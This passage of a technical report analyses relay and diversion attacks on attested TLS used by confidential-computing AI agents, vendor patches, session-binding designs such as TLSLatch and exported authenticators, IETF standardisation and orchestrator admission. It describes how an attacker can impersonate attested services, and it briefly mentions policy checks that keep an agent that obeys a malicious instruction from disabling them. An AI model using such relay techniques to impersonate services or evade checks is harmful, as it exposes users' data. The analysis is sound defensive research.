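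| March 23 and 26 | Cocos AI | Relay using an extracted TLS private key | 7.8 and 7.5 |
| July 29 | Contrast | Relay of attestation evidence | 7.4 |
| August 16 | Cocos AI | Session misbinding in the TDX verifier; acceptance of SEV-SNP evidence with no report data | 9.1 each |
| August 24 | Contrast | Generated policies miss some image substitutions | 9.0–10.0 |
| September 3 | Privasys, five components | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | 7.4 each |
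| September 6 | Privasys client software | Diversion; a gap between checking a state and relying on it | 7.4 and 6.3 |
| September 27 | Contrast before version 1.16.0 | Acceptance of evidence from any genuine machine | 7.4 |

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published entries up to September 6. These cover fewer than 14 separate problems, since three entries describe the original Cocos AI flaw and five describe the same omission in different Privasys components. The most severe entry concerns the policies that Contrast writes for program images, not how evidence is sent in a handshake.

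The researchers also expect 26 more CVEs, with preliminary scores of up to 10. Developers have confirmed eight of these, and the scores of those eight match public advisories, so the 26 probably include CVE numbers for flaws already counted.

The Contrast flaw from September 27 differs from the one in the ESORICS study. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), Contrast accepted any valid report that had the expected measurements and firmware versions, whichever machine it came from. An attacker who could intercept traffic, and could forge reports or extract secrets from a single TEE machine in their physical possession, could therefore impersonate a workload or the Coordinator, which verifies the workloads. M doesn't need A's TLS key, because M can use any machine it can physically open. The flaw is closer to the diversion that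 a stolen attestation key makes possible, though the advisory calls it a relay.

### How the vendors responded

Cocos AI runs confidential computations for several parties. Its "Agent" is a service inside a confidential VM that doesn't need a language model, and users send it commands through a client program. In the vulnerable design, the client opened a new connection for each command and sent a 64-byte nonce. The service generated a new signing key, hashed the public key with the nonce, and put the hash in the report data. The client then calculated the hash itself and compared the two.

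Miladinovic and colleagues concede that the protocol's security rested entirely on the private key staying in the TEE. If the key leaked, attestation added no protection. A policy that names a particular chip would not have helped, since the relayed evidence comes from that chip.

They also acknowledge two problems with the implementation. First, the client sent the nonce in the TLS field for the server's hostname, which was workable for a VM with only one service but could confuse network equipment that reads the field. It would also be awkward for agents that share an address, because load balancers often use that field to choose a destination. Second, the client switched off the TLS library's normal certificate check and relied on its own code, so a bug in that code could leave the connection unverified. The August advisory about missing report data describes such a bug.

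Miladinovic and colleagues planned to adopt the researchers' binder, then explore post-handshake attestation and formally verify their own implementation. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Cocos AI announces that version 0.9.0 achieves G2 using a TLS exporter, and thanks the researchers in Dresden.

Privasys maintains modified TLS libraries for Go and Rust. In July it acknowledged that the CVE applied to both. In its September advisories it reported that the evidence it produced in response to a client's challenge was not tied to the TLS session. On September 4 it archived the intra-handshake code in both libraries and moved to post-handshake attestation. Of the vendors in the study, it made the most complete change.

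Edgeless Systems published its relay advisory for Contrast on July 29. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in September, before version 1.16.0. Contrast used to carry its nonce in the hostname field too, but later moved it to a field meant for application protocol names.

**Meta.** None of the 14 entries comes from Meta, whose Private Processing system runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs. The researchers' September 6 version lists Meta as using only the TLS nonce. A later version cites an updated specification that uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key. The researchers still consider the design vulnerable, but the change does help because M now needs the private key from the server's VM, where before it needed no key from the VM.

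According to Sardar, the original design also had a freshness problem because it used the TLS nonce instead of a separate attestation nonce. He doesn't explain in his slides why a random number the client picks for each connection would be inadequate.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group adopted a demonstration of intra-handshake attestation as a project. By March 2026, nobody had updated it for three years. The relay vulnerability was recorded in its repository on July 17, and the group archived the code five days later.

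The researchers extend their conclusion to proposals that no vendor has to patch. They present proofs, in ProVerif and on paper, that the successor to the withdrawn IETF draft is insecure because its binder contains no shared secret. They also cite a supporting 2025 paper that Sardar wrote with four of the successor's five authors, among others. The successor also includes attestation after the handshake, which Sardar and colleagues concede may prevent relays. They argue that attestation during the handshake then adds unnecessary complexity.

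### Why a security review missed the flaw

Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed Private Processing in 2025 and did not find the relay attack. Sardar and his co-workers attribute this to the review not using formal methods. Miladinovic and colleagues, whose own design had the same kind of flaw, repeat the explanation.

That explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. With a nonce-only binder, a reviewer can work out the relay on paper by asking which connection the evidence belongs to. To use ProVerif, an analyst has to write that question down as a goal, and the tool then searches every order of messages, including ones a reviewer might not consider. But the analyst still has to choose the goal. Sardar and colleagues report that their own previous ProVerif analysis could not find the flaw behind the CVE either.

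Published designs at least allow such checks. The researchers warn against treating the vendors they name as less secure than others, since closed-source products that nobody can inspect may well be worse.

### Does the attack matter if the key stays inside?

Critics mostly accept that the relay works but dispute its importance. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines calling confidential computing's core trust mechanism broken. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He points out that the study assumes sound hardware and that the relayed evidence is genuine. The fault is in how some protocols connect the evidence to the session.

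The researchers' model supports him on this. They also overstate their strongest public endorsement. They write that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has "attested to" the vulnerabilities, but the spokesperson's statement they quote does not mention relays. It says only that confidential computing cannot provide digital sovereignty by itself and still depends on services such as identity and key management.

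The other objection is to the assumption that the attacker may have stolen the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, and that an attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation. Sakurai classes binders that include the server's certificate as robust and only those with just a nonce as weak. ProVerif finds relays against both because the study allows the attacker to hold the private key. By contrast, Sardar (2026) emphasizes in *Intra-handshake.fail*, slides for an IETF hackathon, that the attack needs no physical access.

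This objection does not apply to nonce-only designs, such as Meta's earlier one, because M can relay their evidence without a key from the VM. For designs that include the public key, whether the objection holds depends on where the key comes from. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's community site, also treats this key as the critical point, although it credits the relay finding to the earlier diversion study.

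The critics have a good case if A's software generates a new key for each connection and never exports it. M then has to extract the key between steps 3 and 6, while O is waiting for a reply. If M can read the VM's memory that quickly, it may also be able to take the patient records from it.

The critics' case is weaker if an administrator or a key server supplies A's TLS key, because anyone who holds that key can carry out the relay without breaking any hardware.

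Miladinovic and colleagues argue that this kind of attestation provides less security than one would expect. That is fair when the key has leaked, since an attacker with a server's private key can already impersonate the server in ordinary TLS. But the claim is too broad, because O still learns which software generated the key if the key is still sealed.

Van Lare recommends verifying each enclave first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. He claims that an impostor with identical software could not attest and so would never receive the secret. But M's rented copy of A can attest, so the scheme has the same weakness as a key server that checks only the hardware and the measurement. The service that hands out the secret also needs a protected channel to the enclave. If that channel ties evidence only to a nonce, M can carry out the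 relay attack there and collect the secret.

In the version of September 6, Sardar and colleagues wrote that intra-handshake attestation "does more damage than protection for AI agents". In a later September version, they warned more cautiously of significant risks for agents that rely on it as a security mechanism. The evidence supports the later wording. A weak binder leaves O no worse off than with ordinary TLS if O keeps checking A's web certificate. O is worse off if it drops the certificate and accepts evidence tied only to a nonce, because M can then impersonate A without stealing any key.

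## Tying evidence to one session

M's relay works because A's evidence is equally valid on the connection between M and A and the connection between O and M. Stopping the relay requires evidence that includes something specific to one connection and useless to anyone outside A's VM.

### What an attacker needs

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS and two universities, works out what any such attack requires and then presents a repair. It defines an endpoint-substitution relay, in which O accepts an endpoint whose plaintext M can read and sends it a request. M passes the request to the real A and returns A's answer, so O notices nothing.

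The researchers distinguish three resources that M might hold:

- The service credential lets M pass O's identity check. It is usually the private key of a web certificate. If O asks for no independent identity, M can make up its own.
- An accepted environment is a running TEE whose evidence satisfies O's policy. Some policies accept any genuine chip with the right software, and others also require the operator's authorization.
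- The receiving state is the secret inside A's TEE that the evidence vouches for and that lets its holder receive what O sends.

Either of two combinations is enough for a successful relay:

service credential ∧ accepted environment → relay

service credential ∧ receiving state → relay

If M has an accepted environment, it doesn't need to steal anything from A's VM, because M's own TEE produces genuine evidence. M must also be able to read what arrives in that TEE, for example by opening the machine's case. If M instead has A's receiving state, it can use an ordinary computer, as long as A's evidence still applies to the new connection.

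The researchers don't claim that these are the only ways to break confidentiality. They assume that nobody can forge evidence and that O does its checks correctly, so their analysis doesn't cover the TEE.fail forgeries.

If the key in A's web certificate is also the key attested in the evidence, anyone who steals the service credential also gets the receiving state. The attacker then needs one theft instead of two, and attestation adds no barrier against them.

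### Which secret, and for how long

Self-signed RA-TLS requires no independent credential, so M needs only a genuine TEE it can read to carry out the first combination, which is the diversion attack. To copy the receiver instead, M needs the TLS signing key from the enclave, and that key stays useful until the operator replaces it. A certificate from an authority adds a check on the service's name, but the same key is then used for both that check and attestation.

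HTTPA adds an attested channel on top of HTTPS and keeps the channel's keys separate from the web certificate's key. The attestation evidence authenticates a public key generated in the TEE. The client encrypts fresh secret material to that key, and both ends derive their session keys from it. An attacker who holds only the web certificate's key can terminate the outer HTTPS connection, but the traffic inside is still encrypted with the session keys.

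Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips, has a similar structure. The device encrypts its request to the public keys of attested machines, so M would need a machine's decryption key. The client's policy also requires Apple to have authorized the machine. The researchers point out that this leaves the service dependent on Apple's control of its own deployment.

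In TLS+RA, a design published in 2025 by Sardar and several IETF participants, the evidence depends on the secret from the current key exchange. M would have to steal *y*, the secret number A picked for that one connection.

| Design | Secret M must steal to copy the receiver | Does the service credential supply it? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS, self-signed | TLS signing key | No independent credential exists | Until the operator renews the key |
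| RA-TLS with an authority's certificate | The certified signing key | Yes | As long as the key stays in service |
| HTTPA over HTTPS | Key that unwraps the client's secret material | No | Until the operator renews the key |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Machine's request-decryption key | No | Until the operator renews the key |
| TLS+RA and TLSLatch | Server's secret number *y* | No | One connection |

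The design in the bottom row limits the damage from a theft the most, but the researchers accept that a receiving key may reasonably last longer than one session. The layered designs also suit services behind a gateway that decrypts TLS, because the inner layer stays encrypted all the way to the TEE. If the specialist firm puts such a gateway in front of A, session-bound TLS protects the records only as far as the gateway. To protect them beyond it, the firm would have to let the encrypted connection pass through to A's VM.

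*OpenHTTPA* (King and Wang, 2026) proposes a successor to HTTPA that binds hardware evidence to a session at the HTTP layer. The client and server exchange key shares in HTTP headers, and the evidence covers a hash of that exchange. The client must also check that the CPU's and GPU's evidence carry the same hash, which stops M from adding a report about a GPU that took no part in the session. A returning client can resume with a ticket that contains the old session's master secret and a record of the hardware's state, so the client relies on a past check.

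None of these binders prevents a relay through an accepted environment. If M has A's web key and a genuine machine that M can open, M can do the key exchange inside that machine and get true evidence for it. O needs the organizational endorsements that Sakurai proposes, or some other check on whose machine it has reached.

### A binder made from the shared secret

Sardar and colleagues' repair in the ESORICS paper makes the binder depend on the key exchange. In the relay from the previous section, O and M share *g^xz*, while M and A share *g^my*. If A puts a value derived from its shared secret in the report data, the evidence depends on *g^my*. O computes the expected value from *g^xz*, finds a mismatch and closes the connection. A's TLS signing key doesn't help M, because the shared secret doesn't depend on that key.

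M could try to make the two secrets equal. It could raise O's key share to a power *a* and send *g^xa* to A, then raise A's share to the same power and send *g^ya* to O. Both ends would then compute *g^xya*. But M knows neither *x* nor *y*, so it can't compute that secret or read the records. A binder that also covers the ClientHello and ServerHello exposes even this attempt, because O and A would have seen different key shares.

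Sardar and colleagues acknowledge that the repair still does not meet G3. It also requires both ends to use a modified TLS library that gives the attestation code a secret-dependent value partway through the handshake.

### Evidence through exported authenticators

Post-handshake attestation avoids the problem of timing. With exported authenticators (RFC 9261), the exchange between O and A could go as follows:

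1. O and A complete an ordinary handshake, in which A proves its hostname with its web certificate.
2. O sends a request over the encrypted connection, with a fresh random value in it.
3. A uses TLS's exporter function to compute a value that only the two ends of this connection can know. It puts a hash of that value and O's random value in the report data and asks the platform to sign.
4. A builds a new Certificate message that holds the evidence, signs it together with a value from the connection, and adds a keyed checksum.
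5. O checks the signature and the checksum, computes the exporter value itself, and compares the result with the report data. It sends the records only if everything matches.

The IETF draft for this design adds an extension called cmw_attestation, which carries the evidence inside the Certificate message at step 4. It works in both the background-check and passport models.

This order makes it possible to meet G3, the strongest goal. TLS derives the exporter secret and the application traffic secret from the same transcript, which includes A's certificate and the server's Finished message. Two connections with different application keys therefore have different exporter values.

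The exporter value has to be in the report data, not only in the authenticator's signature. Otherwise M could collect A's evidence over one connection and use A's web key to put it in a valid authenticator for another.

In April 2026, Sardar listed no known attacks on post-handshake attestation. He helped write the proposal, so a formal analysis that others can check will be more useful evidence. Usama and Tiru were still polishing their formal analysis in March and had found points in RFC 9261 that needed corrections.

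They also left open where to put the attestation code. One option is to build it into each protocol that runs over TLS, which for agents would mean Agent2Agent and MCP separately. The other is to put it in a shim, a thin layer between TLS and the application, which participants in the Confidential Computing Consortium's discussions seemed to prefer. A shim could also address Wouters's concern that an application might send data before attestation succeeds, because it could hold the data back until then.

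### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, the NSFOCUS team's design, enforces that delay outside the application and the TLS library, neither of which has to change. It puts this value in the report data:

*b* = H(role, group, *g^y*)

H is a hash function, the role is a tag meaning "server", and the group identifies the mathematical group used in the key exchange. A sends *g^y* openly in its ServerHello, so O can compute *b* from its own copy of the handshake. O doesn't need to send a separate nonce, because evidence that covers a new key share can't be older than the share.

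A small program in A's VM, the observer, watches the network traffic for handshakes. A second program on O's machine, the gate, controls what O sends:

1. The gate lets O's ClientHello through.
2. A's TLS library replies with its key share, certificate, signature and Finished message, as in any handshake.
3. The observer sees the outgoing key share, links it to an open connection on A's machine, and requests evidence that covers *b*.
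4. O's TLS library checks A's certificate and derives its keys. Meanwhile, the gate holds back O's Finished message and any data queued behind it.
5. O verifies the evidence and compares *b* with the key share it received. If they match, the gate releases the queue and stops handling that connection's traffic. If they don't, the gate drops the data.

The observer accepts no key shares from callers, because M could otherwise submit its own *g^z* and receive evidence that A's VM had produced it. The observer requests evidence only for shares it has captured itself, and it first checks again that the connection is still active.

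### The security argument and its limits

The researchers prove a result for one attacker, who controls the network, holds A's web certificate key and can use A's service like any customer. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Evidence is unforgeable, and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- The observer endorses only key shares that A's protected TLS software generated and uses. That software picks a fresh *y* each time and never lets *y* or the resulting keys out of the VM. M also has no other accepted machine that would reveal the request.
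- O compares the evidence with its own handshake and releases data only after both the evidence check and the ordinary TLS checks succeed.
- TLS 1.3 keeps data secret when the secret numbers stay secret, even if the attacker has the certificate's signing key.

If O releases a request, then by the third assumption it has accepted evidence that matches the key share in its own handshake. By the first two, A's protected software generated that share. If M sends O a share whose secret number M knows, no acceptable evidence exists for that share. If M forwards A's share instead, it can't compute the keys, even with the certificate key.

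M's chance of recovering a random ℓ-bit secret through an accepted connection is therefore at most 2^−ℓ, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible probability of breaking the cryptography.

This is a written proof, and the paper reports no check with ProVerif or Tamarin. The proof depends most on the second assumption, which covers the guest's kernel, the TLS library and the observer. Together these contain far more code than the protocol. A flaw like Heartbleed that leaked *y* would break this assumption, although the stolen number would be useful for only one connection.

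The result covers only full TLS handshakes, with session resumption and early data disabled. Supporting resumption would require a rule for whether the secret from the earlier connection still belongs to an accepted VM, and for how long. With early data, O sends a request with its ClientHello, before A has sent any key share for the evidence to cover.

Agent2Agent and MCP clients that rely on either feature to reconnect quickly would have to give it up or accept a weaker guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover M's own accepted machine, a case it excludes by assumption.

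### When both agents attest

So far only A has proved its state. A may also need to know what O runs, for example if A returns billing data that only an approved orchestrator should see. In mutual attestation, each end checks the other's evidence. The intra-handshake drafts have each end send its evidence in its own Certificate message. *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, a summary of a 2026 FOSDEM talk, describes a two-way exchange with exported authenticators.

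In TLSLatch, O's observer produces evidence that covers H(client, group, *g^x*) and sends it to A during the handshake. A verifies it, then requests its own evidence, which covers both *g^y* and O's verified value. O checks the combined value before its gate opens. A needs a gate too, because each end must hold back its data until it has checked the other.

The role tags prevent M from reflecting O's evidence back to it. Suppose O and A ran the same image, as two agents in a fleet might, and the hash left out the role. M could answer O's ClientHello with O's own key share and send back O's own evidence. The measurement and hash would both match, so O would accept its own evidence as A's. M still couldn't compute the session keys, but O would have learned nothing about its peer from the check. With the tags, O expects a hash whose input starts with "server" but receives one whose input starts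 with "client", so it rejects the evidence.

When an agent runs in an SGX enclave, the enclave's evidence doesn't cover the ordinary program outside it that calls the agent. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS with a background program that measures the calling application and adds the result to the certificate. This design trusts the host's Linux kernel, which confidential computing normally does not. In a confidential VM, the caller usually runs inside the measured VM.

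### What session binding costs

The NSFOCUS team ran the TLSLatch test server in a confidential VM with 16 virtual CPUs on Hygon CSV, a Chinese counterpart to SEV-SNP. The clients were a second confidential VM running Linux, a Windows 11 PC and an Apple M4 computer, all with network round trips of about a millisecond or less. Each test opened a new TLS 1.3 connection and sent between 1 KB and 64 MB. The team reported means after dropping the five fastest and five slowest of every 50 requests.

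It compared TLSLatch with native TLS and with three other designs:

- TLS+RA changes the TLS library, so the team ran it only on Linux.
- Trusted Network Gateway (TNG), an open-source gateway, carries traffic through an attested tunnel. Its nested mode runs the application's own TLS connection inside that tunnel.
- Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service encrypts each request a second time for the protected machine.

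With TLSLatch, a 1 KB request took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds more than native TLS. On Linux, TLS+RA took 6.10 milliseconds, so leaving the TLS library unmodified added almost no latency. TLSLatch was 57% to 66% faster than nested TNG. Alibaba's design was faster for these small requests because it reused a key it had already set up.

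The extra time hardly grows with the amount of data, since the gate leaves the path after the check. At 64 MB, TLSLatch took 0.4% to 4.6% longer than native TLS and finished 44% to 82% sooner than Alibaba's design. The extra time stayed around 4 milliseconds even with a 100-millisecond round trip on Linux.

For mutual attestation, the team ran two confidential VMs and sent the same amount of data in each direction:

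| Size each way | Native TLS | TLSLatch, server only | TLSLatch, mutual | TLS+RA, mutual | Nested TNG, mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 2.19 ms | 6.10 ms | 8.88 ms | 10.33 ms | 30.80 ms |
| 1 MB | 6.44 ms | 11.13 ms | 13.94 ms | 15.46 ms | 37.36 ms |
| 16 MB | 54.52 ms | 62.83 ms | 65.74 ms | 62.09 ms | 107.70 ms |
| 64 MB | 193.56 ms | 200.42 ms | 207.93 ms | 206.05 ms | 322.28 ms |

Proving O's state as well adds less than 3 milliseconds up to 16 MB.

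Throughput is a bigger constraint. The hardware took 3.37 milliseconds to produce a report, and the test server produced reports one at a time, so it couldn't exceed about 300 new connections a second. With 64 concurrent clients, TLSLatch reached 271 requests a second and TLS+RA 291, against roughly 3,100 for native TLS. An agent that keeps one connection open for many requests avoids most of this overhead, but it would slow a tool server that many short-lived agents call.

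TLSLatch's batch mode trades protection for speed. Both ends record their handshakes without holding back any traffic, and every five seconds O sends A a list of the handshakes with a fresh challenge. A compares the list with its own records and attests to the result. This mode handled 2,894 requests a second, 94% of the native TLS rate, and each report covered 11 to 18 connections on average.

In batch mode, confirmation arrived 4.4 to 4.7 seconds after the oldest handshake in the batch. By then O would have sent the patient records, so the check can reveal a substitution but not prevent the leak. The researchers offer this mode to customers who already trust an established cloud provider and can accept a late check.

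### Re-attesting a long session

A check at the start of a connection is weak evidence of A's state hours later. Mihalcea lists evidence from connection setup as insufficient when the connection is long-lived and the machine can change. Agents fit that description because an operator can change an agent's model, tools or prompt template without changing the program image, and usually does so more often than the platform changes. A VM may also move to another physical server during maintenance while its work continues.

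O can ask for new evidence at intervals or before particular actions. In an example from Mihalcea's draft, an agent about to start a payment, change a configuration or run a privileged command would first present fresh evidence of its enabled capabilities, policy and permissions. This evidence would be tied to the existing connection and would not require a full new handshake. In the hospital's case, O could demand it before A submits a batch of claims to an insurer.

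New evidence is useful only if it covers what can change. A launch measurement stays the same however often O asks for it, so O also needs runtime measurements, such as the task-by-task hashes in Omega.

A time gap remains between the check and the action. If O checks A every minute, an intruder has up to a minute to change A and change it back. Mihalcea notes that more frequent checks shorten this gap but can't eliminate it, and knows of no current system that guarantees every configuration change follows a policy the relying party accepts.

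The designs differ in how easily they repeat the check. With exported authenticators, O sends another request over the same connection. In TLSLatch, later requests and TLS key updates inherit the original decision, so O has to reconnect to repeat the check. The draft by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues puts the first attestation inside the handshake and lists several options for repeating it, including carrying evidence in an extended key update, sending a new certificate during the connection, and reconnecting.

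### The SEAT group's choice

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group has to choose among these approaches for a standard. The group's charter bans changes to TLS messages and key derivation, and the IETF's announcement of the group requires any solution to allow fresh evidence for each connection. The group also has to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification.

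Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues argue for attestation inside the handshake. A single component handles it, so security does not depend on application code, which tends to be less secure than a widely shared library. Once the handshake completes, each side knows the other's identity and state. Applications need at most some configuration, much as they now need a list of trusted authorities. These advantages are substantial for agents, because developers assemble them from many frameworks and could easily put a post-handshake check in the wrong place.

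Opponents reply that long-lived connections need post-handshake attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake only adds complexity. Sardar and colleagues collected further objections from the group. Participants asked what a combined design adds to post-handshake attestation alone, since O can do a one-time check by requesting attestation right after connecting. They also worried that attackers could exploit the delay while the hardware signs during the handshake.

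The complexity argument is strong for an agent that works on one task for hours. It is weaker for a tool call that lasts a second, where O can get fresh evidence by opening a new connection.

The charter and the relay findings place conflicting demands on intra-handshake designs. In *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues reported in March 2026 that their protocol now met the charter, after they had moved the evidence from a new message into an extension of the Certificate message and separated the binder from TLS's key derivation. Sardar and colleagues object to the new binder because it contains no shared secret. Their own fix modifies CertificateVerify, which the charter appears to forbid. Post-handshake attestation avoids this conflict because TLS already offers the exporter to applications.

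The lack of a shared secret may not by itself make a binder insecure. TLSLatch's binder has none either, and relies on a public key share whose secret half never leaves the VM. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues derive their binder from the handshake messages, including random values from both ends. If that binder covers the whole ServerHello, it also covers A's key share, so the evidence M relays would not match O's handshake.

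That reasoning assumes that A's TLS library runs inside the TEE. The draft also allows a split arrangement in which the library runs outside the TEE and passes the binder in. Whoever controls such a library could request evidence for M's connection. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues acknowledge that the two arrangements often differ in security and that their design still needs formal validation.

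The group had not settled the matter by late 2026. According to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll in March had not read the latest intra-handshake draft. At the same meeting, six participants thought Mihalcea's list of goals was ready for the group to adopt, none disagreed, and 13 had no opinion. Usama and Tiru asked the group to consider adopting the post-handshake draft.

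By November 26, the intra-handshake draft had reached version 09. Its file name still included an author's name, which suggests that no working group had adopted it, because the IETF renames drafts after adoption. Another intra-handshake proposal, FACTS, had been abandoned and archived.

Vendors have moved faster than the group. In their November version, Sardar and colleagues report that Cocos AI has switched to post-handshake attestation, as Privasys had before it. The only implementations they know of that still attest during the handshake are Contrast and Meta's Private Processing.

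## How an orchestrator admits and connects agents

A session-bound connection shows O which VM it has reached. O still needs a list of measurements to accept, and A needs credentials and model weights before it can work. Admission handles both needs. A verifier decides whether a newly started agent may join the system, and a key broker then sends the agent its secrets.

### From startup to the first secret

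Suppose the specialist firm runs ten agents, including A, on Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs each program and restarts programs that fail. Kubernetes starts programs in groups called pods and gives each pod an identity, which the pod normally presents to collect passwords and keys. Whoever controls Kubernetes can therefore give A's identity to a different program.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own confidential VM and releases secrets only against hardware evidence. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by a cloud company that tested the system with IBM Research, describes the sequence:

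1. Kubernetes starts A's pod in its confidential VM.
2. A helper program inside the VM collects the evidence and sends it to the Key Broker Service.
3. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which acts as the verifier.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker applies a separate policy that lists the secrets each workload may have.
5. Another helper program in the VM fetches and unwraps the secrets, and A starts work.

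Steps 3 and 4 are separate because even a genuine, correctly measured B should not have the login that A uses for patient records. NVIDIA's *Attestation* notes that, by default, the software refuses any request without valid evidence.

The most valuable secret is often the key that decrypts a model's weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until the broker releases this key into protected memory. A model company can therefore license its weights to the specialist firm without giving it a readable copy. According to NVIDIA, the design doesn't cover network links between applications, so A and B must still set up their own secure channel.

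Many pods boot the same kernel, so the evidence must also show what runs on top of it. Confidential Containers puts the pod's settings in a document called initdata and includes the document's hash in the evidence. Initdata holds the broker's address, the rules for which program images the VM may run, and a list of the requests the VM will accept from its host. The VM needs to restrict these requests because Kubernetes lets administrators run commands inside a pod and read its output, which would bypass the memory encryption.

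kvant works through an administrator who tries to get in anyway. The VM refuses the command to run a program inside the pod. If the administrator edits initdata to allow it, the hash changes and the broker withholds the secrets. The VM checks the signature on each program image, so it rejects a substituted one. Reading the traffic at the cluster's entrance fails too, provided that the operator configured the entrance to pass encrypted connections through to the VM. A signature check alone would presumably still accept an old, flawed image that the publisher once signed.

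The result also depends on where the protected boundary lies. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a variant of Kubernetes that puts a whole machine, with all its pods, inside one confidential VM. Two pods on that machine have the same launch measurement even if they run different programs, so a broker that relied on that measurement alone could send one pod's secrets to the other. The company had to build a separate identity for each workload.

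### What the coordinator must prove

Whoever runs the verifier can admit any program. If M ran the firm's verifier, M could add the hash of a program that copies patient records to the accepted list. The broker would then send A's keys to that program, and the other agents would have no reason to reject it.

kvant therefore runs its verifier on IBM Hyper Protect, a confidential computing environment on IBM's LinuxONE servers that the operator can't enter. The company calls the resulting chain of trust close to unbreakable. That is a vendor's description, and the move leaves customers needing a way to check the IBM environment.

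Contrast's verifier, the Coordinator, runs in its own confidential VM and enforces a manifest, a file that lists the accepted measurements. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, a user checks the Coordinator with a command-line tool that has the Coordinator's expected measurements built in. That tool is the root of trust for the whole deployment, so the user must make sure their copy is genuine.

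In this example, the hospital is the data owner, a term from Edgeless Systems' *Security overview*. The specialist firm is the workload owner and manages the manifest, while the cloud company operates the cluster. The hospital runs the tool, checks the Coordinator's evidence and retrieves a certificate for the certification authority that serves the agents. The Coordinator issues certificates under that authority only to pods that match the corresponding manifest. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes the evidence and the manifest together as a single statement about the entire deployment.

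The statement is useful only if the hospital reads the manifest, because a genuine Coordinator will enforce even a manifest that admits a program with a hidden log. The firm can also use its own key to replace the manifest later, so Contrast keeps a history of manifests for the hospital to inspect.

### A confidential VM for each agent

Contrast checks each pod once and records the result in a certificate. Before A's software starts, a small program in its VM compares the initdata document with the hash in the evidence and stops if they differ. It then installs a policy that lists the permitted image hashes, environment variables, storage mounts and requests from the host. Because the policy identifies images by hash, it excludes the old signed image.

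The Coordinator compares A's measurement and initdata hash with the manifest and issues a certificate. When A calls B, the two check each other's certificates without asking for hardware evidence.

A coordinator reduces the number of checks. If ten agents attest to one another in pairs, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 mutual attestations, or 90 checks of evidence, because each end checks the other. With a coordinator, they need ten checks, plus one by the hospital on the coordinator. With 100 agents, pairwise attestation takes 9,900 checks, while using a coordinator takes 101. When the firm updates A's image in the ten-agent system, pairwise attestation requires giving the new measurement to the nine other agents, while a coordinator needs one new entry in the manifest.

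In exchange, B relies on someone else's earlier check, and A's certificate remains valid even if A has changed since admission. The admission check also has to withstand the relay attacks described earlier, and Edgeless Systems now advises customers either to list the identifiers of permitted machines in the manifest or to trust the whole network.

The Coordinator stores its manifests on untrusted infrastructure. Manifests aren't secret, but the operator must not alter them. The Coordinator signs a reference to the latest manifest, and each version refers to the previous one by hash, so any change to the history breaks the chain of hashes.

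After a restart, the Coordinator no longer has its signing key and does not admit pods until another Coordinator or a person supplies the secret from which it derives the key. Edgeless Systems recommends running at least three Coordinators so that they can restore one another.

### Many agents in one confidential VM

Separate VMs are slow to start. Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds to boot a confidential VM for one agent, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary VM. They also cite a limit of roughly 500 confidential VMs per SEV-SNP server.

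They simulated a busy service with 64 servers, 10,000 agents and about a million requests from 12 hours of Microsoft Azure traffic. With one confidential VM per agent, the median request waited 1.8 seconds before its agent could run, twice as long as with ordinary containers. At the 99th percentile, the wait was 38.4 seconds, 22.5 times as long as with containers. The Azure records don't show which agent each request was for, so the team assigned agents at random. A service whose users mostly return to a few popular agents would probably have fewer cold starts.

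Omega avoids the extra boots because its agents share one confidential VM. The orchestrator runs one privilege level below the trusted monitor, and the agents and the language model run one level below that. There are too few levels to give each agent its own, so the platform gives each agent a separate address space and blocks direct access to the network.

Starting an agent then takes about a tenth of a second, which is 181 times faster than booting a confidential VM but 3.3 times slower than starting a container. In the simulation, Omega's scheduling delays were close to those of containers. With many idle agents, Omega used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential VMs did.

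When agent A calls agent B inside Omega, the orchestrator checks the message against A's policy and, if the policy allows the call, places the message in memory that B can read. The call uses no network or TLS. The round trip for a single Agent2Agent message was three to seven times faster than over HTTP, and in chains of agents Omega was up to 7.4 times faster than separate confidential VMs. These speedups fall short of the more than tenfold improvement claimed in the paper's introduction.

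Faster messages speed up a whole task only a little because the language model takes most of the time. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, Omega with an 8-billion-parameter model took 5% to 20% less time per step than separate confidential VMs. It was 7% slower than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, partly because those could run the GPU without its confidential mode. The team measured all of this on the prototype without privilege-level isolation.

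### Policies on every message

Omega's orchestrator evaluates policies outside the agents, so an agent that obeys a malicious instruction can't switch off the check. A policy can limit which tools and agents A contacts, which functions it calls, what values it passes, and how many times it repeats a call. It can also require a person to approve an action. The hospital's policy might let A look up records through T but send results only to O.

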